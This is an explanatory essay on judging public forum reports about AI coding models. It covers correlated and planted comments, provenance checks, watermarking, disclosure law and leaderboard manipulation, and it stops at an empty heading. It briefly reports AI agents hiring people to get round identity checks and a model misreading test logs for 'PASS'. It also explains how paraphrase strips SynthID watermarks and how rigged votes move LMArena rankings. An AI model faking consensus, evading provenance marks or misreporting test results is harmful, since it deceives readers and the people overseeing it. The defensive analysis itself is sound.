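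Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024) found something similar in computer simulations in *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*. Each of 64 simulated people had to learn whether a new option was slightly better than an old one, using their own trials and everyone else's reports. They knew what share of the group was unreliable, but not which members. In some groups people took every report at face value, and in others they gave reports less weight the larger that share was.

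When half of the members lied systematically, groups that trusted everyone and reached a verdict were right 39.8% of the time, compared with 98.4% for groups that discounted. When a quarter of the members reported random results, the figures were 97.2% and 97.4%, so discounting made no real difference. Discounting matters most when the false reports push in one direction, as paid praise does.

Ball and colleagues say that groups that discount reports are usually slower to reach the right answer. Their tables support this where the false reports were random, but where half the members lied, the groups that discounted reports typically took 633 steps, compared with 1,118 for the groups that trusted them. The simulated people had a great advantage over forum readers because they were told the exact share of unreliable members.

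### When 500 reports are worth 19

Multiplying the odds once per report is correct only if the reports are independent, and comments on a forum seldom are. The effective number of reports is the number of independent reports that would carry as much information as a set of partly copied or correlated ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reports and r is the average correlation between two of them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The formula comes from survey statistics. Correlation multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the effective number of reports is n divided by that factor. With 500 reports and r = 0.05, the effective number is about 19.

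| Correlation r | 500 reports are worth | 5,000 reports are worth | Margin of error on the 65%, with 500 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 5,000 | ±4 points |
| 0.01 | 83 | 98 | ±10 points |
| 0.05 | 19 | 20 | ±21 points |
| 0.10 | 10 | 10 | ±30 points |

Even a correlation of 0.05 has a large effect when each report shares it with 499 others. The effective number of reports can never exceed 1 ÷ r, so collecting ten times as many comments would barely help. At r = 0.05, the genuine share for Codex could be anywhere from about 44% to 86%, so its majority would be in doubt even if no comments were fake. Nobody has measured r for these forums, so 0.05 is only an illustration, though it doesn't seem too high for people who read the same threads every day.

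Honest users who copy each other reduce the effective number of independent opinions as much as a campaign of the same size does. If 75 of the 500 commenters had taken their opinion from one popular video and the other 425 had made up their own minds, the effective number would be about 41, the same as if one marketer had posted those 75 comments. The marketer's comments do more damage because they also push the average in a chosen direction, which is the effect the contamination limits address.

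Lake reported that Sam Altman mentioned this kind of drift among real people in his remarks on the Codex posts. A shared event can have the same effect. If Anthropic tightened its limits, hundreds of people could turn against Claude Code in the same week, and they would all be telling the truth. Their comments would be good evidence about the limits but would offer little evidence about which model is better.

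People used to be able to recognize copied posts by their identical wording. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that groups of cooperating AI agents could infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. Such agents can word every comment differently, which would make r look much lower than it is.

Researchers have measured this kind of correlation among AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges pick the better of two answers more than a thousand times. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In some sets of comparisons, treating every vote as independent produced a "significant" difference in up to 28% of cases where a more careful test found none. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a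 similar result, summarized in its title, for models from seven families.

The effective number doesn't measure accuracy. Hossain and colleagues estimated that three leading models from different companies were worth only 1.4 independent judges, yet their majority was right 93% of the time. A mixed panel of 11, worth 3.8, was right slightly less often. A few careful testers can therefore be more useful than a varied crowd, even if they think alike.

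*Reddit Sentiment Monitor* (2026), a summary that an AI assistant compiled on 30 March, later repeated the dashboard's numbers, reporting that 65.3% of developers preferred Codex, or 79.9% when weighted by upvotes. It described the source as a survey of "500+" Reddit developers and listed a survey on the blogging site DEV.to among its sources. In *Claude Code vs Codex 2026* (2026), a post on that site, Quantum Jump Club says it collected more than 500 comments from the dashboard's three forums, r/ClaudeCode, r/codex and r/ChatGPTCoding.

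The group may have done its own count, but the 79.9% in the AI summary almost certainly comes from the dashboard, because it matches the October figure to the decimal. The three pages probably all drew on one set of comments, so someone who found them in March might have wrongly thought that three studies agreed. The comments were also five months old by then and described versions of the tools that had since changed.

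### When distrust costs more

A reader who has learned all this may start throwing out anything that looks suspicious. Those suspicions can be mistaken, often about opinions the reader disagrees with. *Disagree?* (2021) asked 151 people to judge whether 24 Twitter accounts were people or bots. Some participants tended to call an ambiguous account a bot when they disagreed with its opinions. *Not our kind of crowd!* likewise found that partisanship distorted Americans' ability to identify bots. Fans of a coding tool may not be as partisan as voters, but one Hacker News reader doubted that the enthusiasm for Codex was "legitimate" because he hadn't seen it anywhere else.

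Suppose all 500 comments are genuine, 65% favour Codex and the rest favour Claude Code. If a fan of Claude Code dismisses half of the comments favouring Codex and a tenth of those favouring Claude Code, the Codex share falls to 50.8%. Somebody would have to add about 140 comments praising Claude Code, about 22% of the new total, to have the same effect.

Communities also look for different signs of AI writing. According to *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), students take a neutral, unemotional tone as a sign of AI, while Wikipedia editors suspect enthusiasm and promotional language. If a forum adopted the editors' rule, the posts it discarded would mostly be praise. Dibia found reviewers who called two books AI-generated although neither could contain text from a language model. In the Hacker News thread, a programmer with 30 years' experience wrote that Codex had made coding enjoyable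 again. Another user replied that the comment was obviously human but that its phrasing had still set off his "inner LLM detector".

Whether it makes sense to discard a suspicious post depends on the costs. Let q be the probability that the post is planted, B the cost of believing a planted post and D the cost of discarding a true one. Discarding costs more on average when

(1 − q) × D > q × B, or q < D ÷ (B + D)

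If believing a planted post does as much harm as discarding a genuine one, a reader should discard only posts that are more likely than not to be planted, and few suspicions are that well founded. If 10% of posts are planted and readers recognise them about as well as they recognised tweets from fine-tuned models, a post they suspect has an 11.5% chance of being planted. Discarding it would then make sense only if believing a planted post did at least 7.7 times as much harm as discarding a genuine one.

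An engineer looking for faults, by contrast, has much more to lose by ignoring a true bug report than by checking a planted one. The planted report wastes an hour or two, but ignoring the true one may leave a fault in place for weeks, as happened with Claude in 2025. An official deciding whether to connect a model to hospital records has more to fear from planted praise, and might reasonably ignore praise that has even a modest chance of being fake.

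In *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) modelled how people judge news, treating accepting misinformation and rejecting reliable news as equally harmful. In their model, 5% of items are misinformation, and people accept 60% of reliable items and 30% of misinformation. The score is the share of all items that are reliable and accepted, minus the share that are misinformation and accepted. Persuading people to reject all misinformation would add 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points. But the score would fall by 0.95 points for each percentage-point drop in acceptance of reliable items, so a drop from 60% to about 58.4% would cancel the whole benefit. In the researchers' simulations, an even smaller drop of about one percentage point was enough to cancel it.

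If 15% of items were false, the break-even drop would be about 5.3 points by the same arithmetic, so more suspicion can be justified in a heavily contaminated forum. The researchers acknowledge that the model leaves out the possibility of a single false item doing exceptional damage.

Readers can also give a report less weight instead of discarding it. In the earlier example, praise still multiplied the odds by 1.9 with 20% contamination, and even with 90% the factor would be slightly above 1. These factors assume that good and poor models attract the same share of planted praise. If the makers of poor models advertised so heavily that 60% of reports were planted, against 10% for good ones, praise would make up 62% of the reports on a poor model and 63% on a good one. Praise would then be almost no evidence of quality, and with slightly more advertising for poor models it would count against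 a model. But readers shouldn't assume that planted praise is mainly a sign of poor models, since DeepSeek's R1 was capable and also attracted suspicious accounts.

Widespread suspicion can also discourage people from posting honest reports. One participant in the Hacker News thread had recently bought a product from the driver-assistance company comma.ai and recommended it to everyone he knew, but was embarrassed to praise it online in case people accused him of being paid. If a fifth of the 425 genuine commenters in the example stayed silent for that reason, the 75 planted comments would rise from 15% to 18% of the total.

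## What proof of origin can establish

The comma.ai customer who was embarrassed to praise a product he liked could not easily show that nobody had paid him. He could have posted a receipt, but a paid promoter may have one too. Provenance means checkable information about where a post, an account or a piece of evidence came from. It can concern the account, the text, the poster's interests or the event that the post describes, and good proof of one is often no evidence about the others.

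### Account history and karma minimums

The simplest check on an account is to look at its age and karma, but both can be bought. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) lists prices advertised by sellers on 2 November: 9 cents for a new Reddit account, 56 cents for one registered in 2022, and 20 cents for a made-to-order comment from an aged account. At 20 cents each, the 150 planted comments that could have erased the Codex majority on waprin's dashboard would cost $30, compared with about $11,000 from one agency. Some sellers may not deliver, and moderators would remove some of the comments.

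Requiring karma can still make a campaign more expensive. A post from an account with at least 500 karma cost $15. In 2026 r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own computers, introduced karma minimums and tightened its rule on self-promotion. The moderators based the minimums on patterns of abuse they had seen, according to AI-Radar's *A Cleaner Environment for On-Premise LLMs*, and a program now immediately removes posts that break the rules. TokenFeed reports that members were flagging far fewer posts after a week.

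That is encouraging, but members only flag posts they recognise as spam, so the drop is weak evidence that well-disguised promotion has also fallen. The minimums also shut out honest newcomers, including anyone who opens an account just to report a fault.

### Reddit's checks for humans

On 25 March 2026 Reddit announced that it would ask some accounts to show that a human was behind them. It checks only accounts whose behaviour looks automated, for example because they post very fast. PPC Land (2026) describes three methods:

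- **Passkeys** are logins stored on a device, which the user approves with a physical action such as a touch. They suggest that a human was present, but one human can approve many accounts.
- **Biometric services** such as World ID can show that each account belongs to a different individual, without giving Reddit a name.
- **Government ID** is Reddit's least preferred option, for places such as the UK and Australia where the law requires it.

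Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, as saying the aim of human verification was to "confirm there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that Reddit wants outside services to do the checking, so that Reddit never learns the person's identity and the services never learn the username. Reddit lets each community set its own rules on AI-written text.

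Novaknown argues that the University of Zurich's accounts on r/changemyview would have passed verification, because researchers were running them. They probably would have passed a passkey check, but the team had dozens of accounts, and a limit of one account per person would have stopped most of them.

Some users worried about false alarms. One said she had lost her Instagram account after the site mistook her for a bot, and that she couldn't get it back even after sending videos of herself. Reddit also uses members' reports to decide which accounts look suspicious, so fans of an AI model could report one of its critics to try to get that person checked.

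### One credential per person

A personhood credential would let people show that they are real without giving a name, and would limit how many accounts each of them could have. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set out how such a system could work:

1. An issuer, such as a tax office, checks that the applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential from it.
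2. The person's device stores the credential.
3. When a forum asks for proof, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The forum sees a pseudonym that stays the same on that forum and differs everywhere else. It can therefore refuse a second account or ban a cheat, but neither it nor the issuer can follow the person around the web.

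The system relies on the fact that AI can't pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. The limit on accounts is looser when a forum accepts credentials from several issuers. With four issuers and one account per credential, each person could have four accounts, so 75 fake accounts would require at least 19 people.

Those people may be easy to hire. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes Idena, which verified humans by having them all take a test at the same time. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of its accounts, often by paying participants for access. The paper also cites a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include getting around identity checks, at a median price of $25. If one verified account cost that much, 75 would cost $1,875. That is 125 times the price of 75 comments at 20 cents each, but many companies could afford it.

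A verified person can also be a paid promoter or paste in a chatbot's text. As far as anyone knows, most of the students Jenni AI paid for videos were real people, who would have qualified for credentials. Porcelli's own design, which uses the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer, "says nothing about content". It also can't yet enforce a limit per person, because current wallets let users delete a pseudonym and get another. Any check on an account also depends on keeping the login secure, and Moltbook's exposed keys let strangers post as any agent.

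Adler and colleagues respond to the objections that about 850 million people have no official identity document and that refugees may find it especially hard to get a personhood credential. They reply that issuers could accept other evidence, and that websites could ask for credentials only for extra features. They also argue that some of the 3.3 billion people who lack an official digital identity for online transactions might find a personhood credential easier to get. That depends on who builds the system. Porcelli's version excludes people who live outside the EU and anyone without a suitable device.

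Cryptography alone doesn't guarantee privacy. The credential doesn't link a person's accounts, but websites can still recognise people by their browser or network address. Some people will say less if they merely fear exposure, and readers may start to discount anyone without a credential. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to its critics. Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers partly for this reason, but Porcelli concedes that a state could revoke people's credentials even in the ideal version of his design.

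For a forum about AI models, an optional badge therefore seems better than a requirement. Employees who know about a fault in their company's model may be among the most useful posters, and they have good reasons to avoid any identity check.

### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model leaves in its choice of words. Google uses one called SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot. As Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain, the system adds a step each time the model picks a word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word):

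1. The model gives each possible next word a probability, as usual.
2. The system combines the previous four words with a secret key to produce a random-looking number, the seed.
3. The seed gives every possible word a score of 0 or 1, and it does so again for each round of a tournament.
4. The system draws candidate words according to the model's probabilities and pairs them off. The higher score wins each pair, with ties settled at random, and the winner of the last round goes into the text.

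To test a text, somebody with the key works out the same scores again and averages them:

score = (sum of the scores of every word in every round) ÷ (number of words × number of rounds)

Ordinary text averages about 0.5 because its author chose the words without regard to the key, while marked text averages higher. The test doesn't require access to the model.

A simplified version with one round shows why length matters. Suppose the model gives three possible next words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Two draws produce different words 62% of the time, and then the winner scores 1 with probability ¾. If both draws produce the same word, the probability is only ½. The average score is therefore 0.62 × 0.75 + 0.38 × 0.5 ≈ 0.66. Over 100 such words, unmarked text would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so 0.66 would be clear evidence of a watermark. In a 25-word comment, the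 standard deviation is 0.1, and about one unmarked comment in 20 would score that high. A watermark is even harder to detect in predictable text. If one word had a probability of 95% every time, the average would be 0.52, and even 100 words would provide almost no evidence. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which extract more evidence from each word, but watermarks are still harder to detect in short or predictable texts.

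Editing damages the watermark because each word's score depends on that word and the four before it. Replacing 10% of the words at random leaves about 59% of the scores intact (0.9⁵), and replacing 20% leaves about 33%.

Tests of rewritten text confirm the problem. *SAMark* (2026), which proposes a rival watermark tied to meaning, found SynthID in at least 99% of texts in the easiest test but in only 23–59% after various attacks. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reported worse results for a research version of SynthID. That version clearly identified only 59 of the marked texts (20%), and paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of them. It also wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts. The two papers' results for unedited text differ so much that set-up and thresholds must matter a great deal, and neither result necessarily applies to the version Google runs.

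A watermark that carried a longer message, such as the account that requested the text, would be more useful to investigators but also more fragile. In *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), no method could recover a complete 32-bit message once someone had changed 10% of the words.

A watermark shows that a particular company's model chose most of the words, but those words could still describe a real user's experience. A missing watermark proves very little, since many models don't add one and people who run an open model themselves can sometimes delete the watermarking code.

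### Signed metadata and labels

C2PA, a technical standard backed by camera makers and software companies, lets devices and programs attach a signed record to a file. The record lists the device or program that made the file and any later edits, and includes a digital fingerprint of the contents. If anyone changes the contents without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches. But taking a screenshot or uploading the file can remove the record, and a plain forum comment usually has no file to attach one to. Even a valid signature on a screenshot of a chat wouldn't prove much, because anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser before taking the screenshot.

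Forums can ask people to say when they have used AI. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, tried this and found that people who had barely used AI added needless notices. Others posted low-effort AI text under a notice claiming they had substantially edited it. Since 3 July, the forum has automatically labelled posts using the detector Pangram, in four bands from no label to "~Entirely AI Written". Authors can check the label on a draft and dispute it. The moderators call Pangram "remarkably accurate", but they rarely know for certain how a post was written.

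The stricter *Discourse LLM Policy* on the forum for NixOS, a version of the Linux operating system, bans posts composed by AI but sensibly allows AI translations if the author names the tool. A Korean engineer could therefore still write a bug report in Korean and post an English translation.

### Disclosure of payment

A disclosure such as "the company paid me for this" is easy to write, but it mainly identifies honest promoters. None of the Jenni AI videos that Indicator reviewed had one, so the lack of a disclosure is weak evidence that nobody paid. Forum rules have the same problem. The notice *Prohibited*, on a forum run by the education company DeepLearning.AI, bans posts that disguise a brand mention as a "personal journey", and moderators have to guess which posts are sincere.

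The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, adds legal penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation. It forbids businesses to write, sell or knowingly buy reviews and testimonials, human or AI-written, that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. Businesses also may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. A general forum may not count as a review site, but the rule also covers promotional messages that people would take for a customer's own experience. If a company had a fake user praise its coding tool on Reddit, the rule would probably apply. It would not cover an unpaid fan's post or an embassy's praise of DeepSeek. The agency still has to trace the post to a business, which outsiders could not do in most of the documented cases.

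Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers AI-generated content but doesn't require anyone to disclose payment. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The law firm Cobalt (2026) notes that companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Amendments that took effect in July delayed the Act's separate rules for many high-risk systems until December 2027 or later (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

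Two of the duties in Article 50 could affect posts about AI models. The first requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read and to provide a way to detect it. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) exempt source code, translation, grammar correction and light polishing, but not rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. An invented review would therefore generally need a mark, while a bug report that AI only corrected would not. However, companies only have to do what is technically feasible, and the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve the marks.

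The second duty falls on people and organisations that use AI professionally. They must visibly label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless somebody has checked its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The duty therefore does not cover a hobbyist's post about Claude. It probably does not cover most marketing agency posts either, because the Commission excludes advertising text unless it makes claims about subjects such as health or consumer safety. A planted comment that a model is good at spreadsheets would probably need no label, but a clinic's AI-written article on whether patients can trust the model's advice probably would. The rules for video are stricter, and an AI-generated influencer who appears to test a sponsored product needs a label.

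Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The guidelines aren't binding, and neither is the accompanying code of practice, which around 190 organisations had signed by the end of July (Paul, Weiss). EU consumer law separately bans traders from commissioning false reviews, and probably applies to planted praise more often than Article 50 does.

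### A record that others can rerun

A claim about what a model can do is easiest to check if other people can give the model the same task. For that they need more than a description of the result:

- **The full transcript**, including every correction the user made.
- **The exact model version and the date.** Companies update and withdraw models.
- **The product and its settings.** Claude Code got worse in spring 2026 without any change to the models.
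- **The starting files and the finished code**, so that others can look for faults. Kelsey Piper's app worked but contained subtly wrong recordings of English sounds.
- **The logs of what the model did.** They could reveal that it had searched test output for the word "PASS" and missed the failures.
- **The number of attempts**, including the failures.

When other people can rerun the task, it matters much less who posted the claim. Even a post that a chatbot wrote for an anonymous, paid account can provide good evidence if strangers get the same result. Praise for a model provides very little, even from a verified person who wasn't paid. Matt Shumer made his claims about Reflection 70B under his own name, and they failed when other people ran the model and couldn't reproduce his results.

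Records are easy to forge because a chatbot can write a convincing log in seconds. AI also made the documents in the food-delivery hoax quick to produce. A code repository shows that a program works, but a person may have written the program, and the author can set the dates on the repository's entries. Some AI companies let users share a conversation through a link on the company's site, which is better evidence than a screenshot because the user can't easily alter the text. The shared conversation may still omit instructions the user gave the model earlier.

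Rerunning the task exposes most of these forgeries, provided the reader does it or trusts the person who did, because fake accounts can also reply "works for me". Members of r/LocalLLaMA have complained that AI-generated benchmark reports are flooding the forum, according to Techyon's *The Proliferation of AI-Generated Noise*, so test results deserve little trust without the files behind them. Changing the task slightly also helps, in case the original prompt contained part of the answer or the poster picked the one example that worked.

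Models give different answers to the same prompt, so a single rerun is seldom enough to confirm or refute a claim about what a model can do. Suppose somebody posts that a model "usually" builds a working app from one prompt, and ten independent reruns all fail. If the model succeeded 60% of the time, ten reruns would all fail only about once in 10,000 tries (0.4¹⁰), so the claim is almost certainly wrong for that prompt and set-up. A claim that the model can do it at all is much harder to refute, because a model that succeeds one time in five would still fail ten times in a row in 11% of cases.

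Honest complaints about rare faults are the hardest to confirm by rerunning a prompt. In early August 2025, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. Someone who sent 100 independent requests to check a complaint would have had a 55% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and would have needed about 373 requests for a 95% chance. A misrouted request might still have produced a good answer. Requests from the same user also tended to keep going to the same servers, so a checker with a different account could have sent hundreds of requests without seeing the fault. Failure to reproduce a result is therefore much stronger evidence against a claim that a model is reliable than against a report of an occasional fault.

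Other claims can't be rerun. Nobody can repeat the month in which GPT-5.6 Sol kept a colleague's inbox at Every empty, and a company may not want to publish the code that a model broke. The poster's honesty matters more in these cases, so proof about the account and payment is more useful.

| Proof about | Examples | Cost | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account | Age and karma, Reddit's human checks, personhood credentials | Little for age and karma; credentials need new systems and exclude some people | That a person is probably behind the account, and with credentials a limit on accounts per person | Whether somebody paid or hired that person, what wrote the text, whether the claim is true |
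| The text | Watermarks, signed metadata, labels | Low for the reader; AI companies and forums do most of the work | That a particular model or program probably produced the text or file | Edited, short and unmarked texts; whether the experience was real |
| The interest | Disclosure of payment, US and EU rules on fake reviews | Almost nothing for the poster; investigations are expensive | That a poster who admits to being paid has a motive | Hidden payments; whether the claim is true |
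| The event | Transcript, model version, settings, code, logs, number of attempts | Time and some loss of privacy for the poster; repeated runs for the checker | That the model can do the task, and roughly how often | Rare faults, private or long-term use, models that have since changed |

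## How to weigh public reports about a new model

Few readers can check more than one or two of the claims they see in the week after a release, so they need a policy for weighing the rest. Researchers have tested some of the obvious policies, mostly in simulations, while others are reasonable but untested.

### Ignoring, discounting and sorting posts

Anyone who ignored forums in August 2025 and waited for tests would have missed faults in Claude that users noticed before Anthropic's tests detected them. Ignoring forums does exclude every post planted there, and Zhang and colleagues found that research agents wrote reports of almost the same graded quality without user-written sites. But tests can be flawed too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that Epoch verified one benchmark in its latest reviews, found three flawed,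 and lacked the information to judge four others.

Other readers discount every report equally, for example by counting each post as half a post. This guards against overconfidence but doesn't change the balance of opinion. If 65% of 500 comments favour Codex, the figure is still 65% after each comment is counted as half. An equal discount also reduces the weight of complaints, even though planted praise barely weakens them as evidence. The best support for discounting comes from simulations by Ball and colleagues, but forum readers have to guess the share of unreliable reports, which the simulated people knew. Readers willing to set an upper limit on that share can instead use the range from Horowitz and Manski's formula.

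Weighting by checkable detail means giving more weight to posts that other people could test. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that companies publish benchmark scores but disclose very little about the set-up, harness, prompts, tools, sampling or grading. Going by published scores alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 looked like the best model for agentic coding in the week GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 came out, a conclusion Marie distrusted. The same missing details make a good checklist for forum posts.

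Detail in a post is useful evidence only if someone can check it. Joos and colleagues found that readers trusted LinkedIn posts more when a chatbot had added an idea to them, so giving weight to detail whether or not it can be checked will favor posts written with a chatbot's help. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who weight posts by checkable detail judge models more accurately.

A stated bias can also be useful, because praise from a rival's fan is stronger evidence than praise from an admirer, if the writer really is a fan. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, says that he likes Claude and runs his whole AI agent on Anthropic's models, but calls OpenAI's Astra a generation ahead at using his computer. Anyone can claim to be a fan, and the suspect UI Bakery posts also mentioned a competitor before recommending the product. In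 Jozefiak's case, readers can look up earlier posts about his agent on his named blog.

Readers should decide what they are looking for before they start. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition, seven of them in one long evening. He wrote down four things to look for first, but a script he used to check his scoring showed that his standard had still dropped by three quarters of a level. This evidence comes from only one judge and eight reports, but the standard of someone who skims 40 posts without written criteria will probably drift at least as much.

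Grouping copied reports means counting posts that share wording, a link or a source as one report. The arithmetic for calculating the effective number of reports is well established, but finding the groups is hard because an AI can word every copy differently. A check based on who is posting, regardless of wording, is therefore useful.

### A test for concentration

Peter Vijeh, who runs a website for knife collectors, wanted to know whether brands were planting recommendations in the forums he reads. Vijeh (2026), in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, analysed 51,129 comments from six knife forums on Reddit. The method needs no guess about which comments are fake:

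1. Software picked out the brand names in every comment.
2. Vijeh took the 987 accounts with at least ten comments and scored each by how often it named a brand, with extra weight for repeating the same one. The top 5%, or 49 accounts, were the brand-heavy group.
3. He identified buying threads by phrases such as "should I buy" and "best knife". The 987 accounts had named brands 1,471 times in those threads, and he worked out the brand-heavy group's share.
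4. To see what share to expect by chance, he left every brand mention in its thread and reassigned the authors' names at random. He did this 1,000 times.

The reassignment keeps each account's total the same, so an account that wrote 1% of all brand mentions should write about 1% of those in buying threads. The brand-heavy accounts wrote 11.3% of the buying-thread mentions (about 166), against 7.9% (about 116) expected by chance. For one brand of chef's knife, they wrote 31% of the mentions, against an expected 8%. If Vijeh picked that brand because it looked unusual, luck explains more of the gap than the two figures suggest, since some brand will always look the most concentrated.

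The concentration in this result doesn't show that anyone was paid. A devoted fan, or a knife maker's employee posting in their free time, would produce the same pattern. Vijeh also looked up the accounts' full histories. The typical account was 4.5 years old and had posted in 66 forums, the same as in a comparison group. That is consistent with ordinary enthusiasts, but it doesn't rule out marketers, because they buy old accounts.

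Vijeh's result depended on when he collected the comments. His program first saved them soon after each post appeared, which gave him 21,673 comments and about 800 mentions in buying threads. The brand-heavy share was then 7.6%, against 7.1% expected by chance, and the test detected no excess. The excess appeared only after he went back to posts more than two days old and collected the later replies. Someone who ran the same check on a model's launch day would probably learn very little.

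A clean result is weak evidence because the test leaves out accounts with fewer than ten comments and would probably miss a campaign that used each account only once, as may have happened with the UI Bakery posts. To apply the test to a forum about AI, the reader would look at models instead of brands, and at threads asking which model to use instead of buying threads. A general programming forum would suit the test better than r/ClaudeCode, where nearly everyone names the same product. If the test finds concentration, the reader can, without accusing anybody, count each account once and check whether the majority opinion is still the majority.

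Vijeh says that AI drafted his article from his outline and analysis records, and that he then edited it. A reader who discards AI-written text would discard this study. But he published the code and data for the buying-thread figures, so anyone can recalculate them. Nobody else can check the comparison of account histories, because he withheld the usernames.

### Known users and random samples

A reader can also choose a fixed panel, say 20 experienced users, before the next release and read only their reports. Fake accounts can't join, and over several releases the reader learns each member's habits. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) is a good example of the kind of report a panel member can provide. Mollick says he had access before the launch, quotes the prompt he used for a demonstration video, and adds that the video was the first attempt, without further feedback from him.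 Readers can try the prompt themselves and take his early access into account.

Companies can still influence a panel, because they decide who gets access and on what terms. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, said it was doing similar work with Grok and Fable but had written up OpenAI's Astra because OpenAI was "most generous with trial limits". Those limits affected what readers saw without OpenAI needing to dictate the verdict.

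Panel members also read each other, so their opinions may not be fully independent. Mowshowitz (2026), for example, cites Mollick's verdict near the top of *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Mowshowitz says the customer testimonials for the model are AI-written, but he still considers them and finds the recent ones more substantial than before. Reports also often lack comparisons. *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities*, a review on the forum LessWrong, warns that it mostly looks at Fable 5.1 in isolation, as do most of the people whose reactions it collects. A panel would be more useful if every member ran the same few tasks on the old model and the new one.

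No one has tested whether a panel judges models better than a crowd, but a reader could do so by recording each panel member's claims in the first week and scoring them against later tests. No expert panel or forecasting group appears to have published a rule for weighing anecdotes about AI models. METR's comparison of benchmarks, trials and surveys comes closest.

A survey of a random sample gives quiet users the same weight as keen ones, and fake accounts can't volunteer for it. If 65% of 400 randomly chosen users preferred Codex, the margin of error would be about ±5 points, compared with ±21 for 500 forum comments with a correlation of 0.05. But only the company has a full list of its users, and many of the people selected won't reply. A survey is also a poor way to find rare faults, because a fault that hit 0.8% of users would affect only about three people in a sample of 400. Random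 sampling also can't correct mistakes like those of the developers in METR's first trial, who misjudged how much time they had saved.

Usage data avoid some of these problems. *The Epoch Brief* for 8 October (Stewart, 2026) describes data showing that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. It also describes a tool for exploring ChatGPT use, built on metadata from 8.3 million messages. Such data are much better evidence of a product's popularity than a busy forum is, but they don't show whether its answers were right.

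### Crowd-voted leaderboards

LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena, collects opinions in a more structured way than a forum does. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site reveals the names only after the vote. The voter doesn't have to remember how last month's model performed, and a model's reputation can't influence an honest vote.

The site turns the votes into ratings. On its scale, the chance that users prefer model A to model B is

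P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points means that users prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time. A lead of 10 points means they prefer it 51.4% of the time, a difference hardly anyone would notice in daily use. Models near the top often have similar ratings, so their order can depend on very few votes, even when nobody cheats. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) showed that removing a handful of votes can change which models come top.

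Voters can also cheat. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that they could usually tell which unnamed model had written an answer, so a dishonest voter could favour one. They simulated this on past votes, not on the live site. Moving a model one place within the top five usually took fewer than 1,000 dishonest votes, and low-ranked models were easier to move. But the attacker had to go through tens of thousands of match-ups in most cases, because the chosen model seldom came up. In a similar simulation, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used a more efficient method and improved a model's ranking with hundreds of rigged votes, though the ranking was based on about 1.7 million.

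Both teams warned Chatbot Arena months before they published. The site said at the time that it knew of no real attempts to manipulate its ranking. It already had bot protection, limits on each user's activity, and software to spot suspicious voters, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs.

Huang and colleagues tested a defence that compares each user's votes with the usual pattern. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever the model they were targeting wasn't involved, but not those who followed the public ranking in those match-ups. Publishing a slightly altered ranking made the second kind of attacker easier to catch, but the more the site altered the ranking, the less accurate it became for everyone else.

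They assessed logins, limits and CAPTCHAs by reasoning about costs, without running a trial. An attacker who needs N actions and can take m per account needs about N ÷ m accounts, so a tenfold cut in m means ten times as many accounts. They concluded that these defences make an attack much more expensive, although a rich attacker could still hire real people to vote. Min and colleagues also tried several defences and called for stronger ones.

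Even honest votes only measure which answer people liked, and voters may not notice when the better-looking answer is wrong. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* cites research showing that large companies could also test several versions privately and report only the best. A high rating is therefore decent evidence that people like a model's answers, but weaker evidence that it can do a particular job.

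### Grading a model's work by hand

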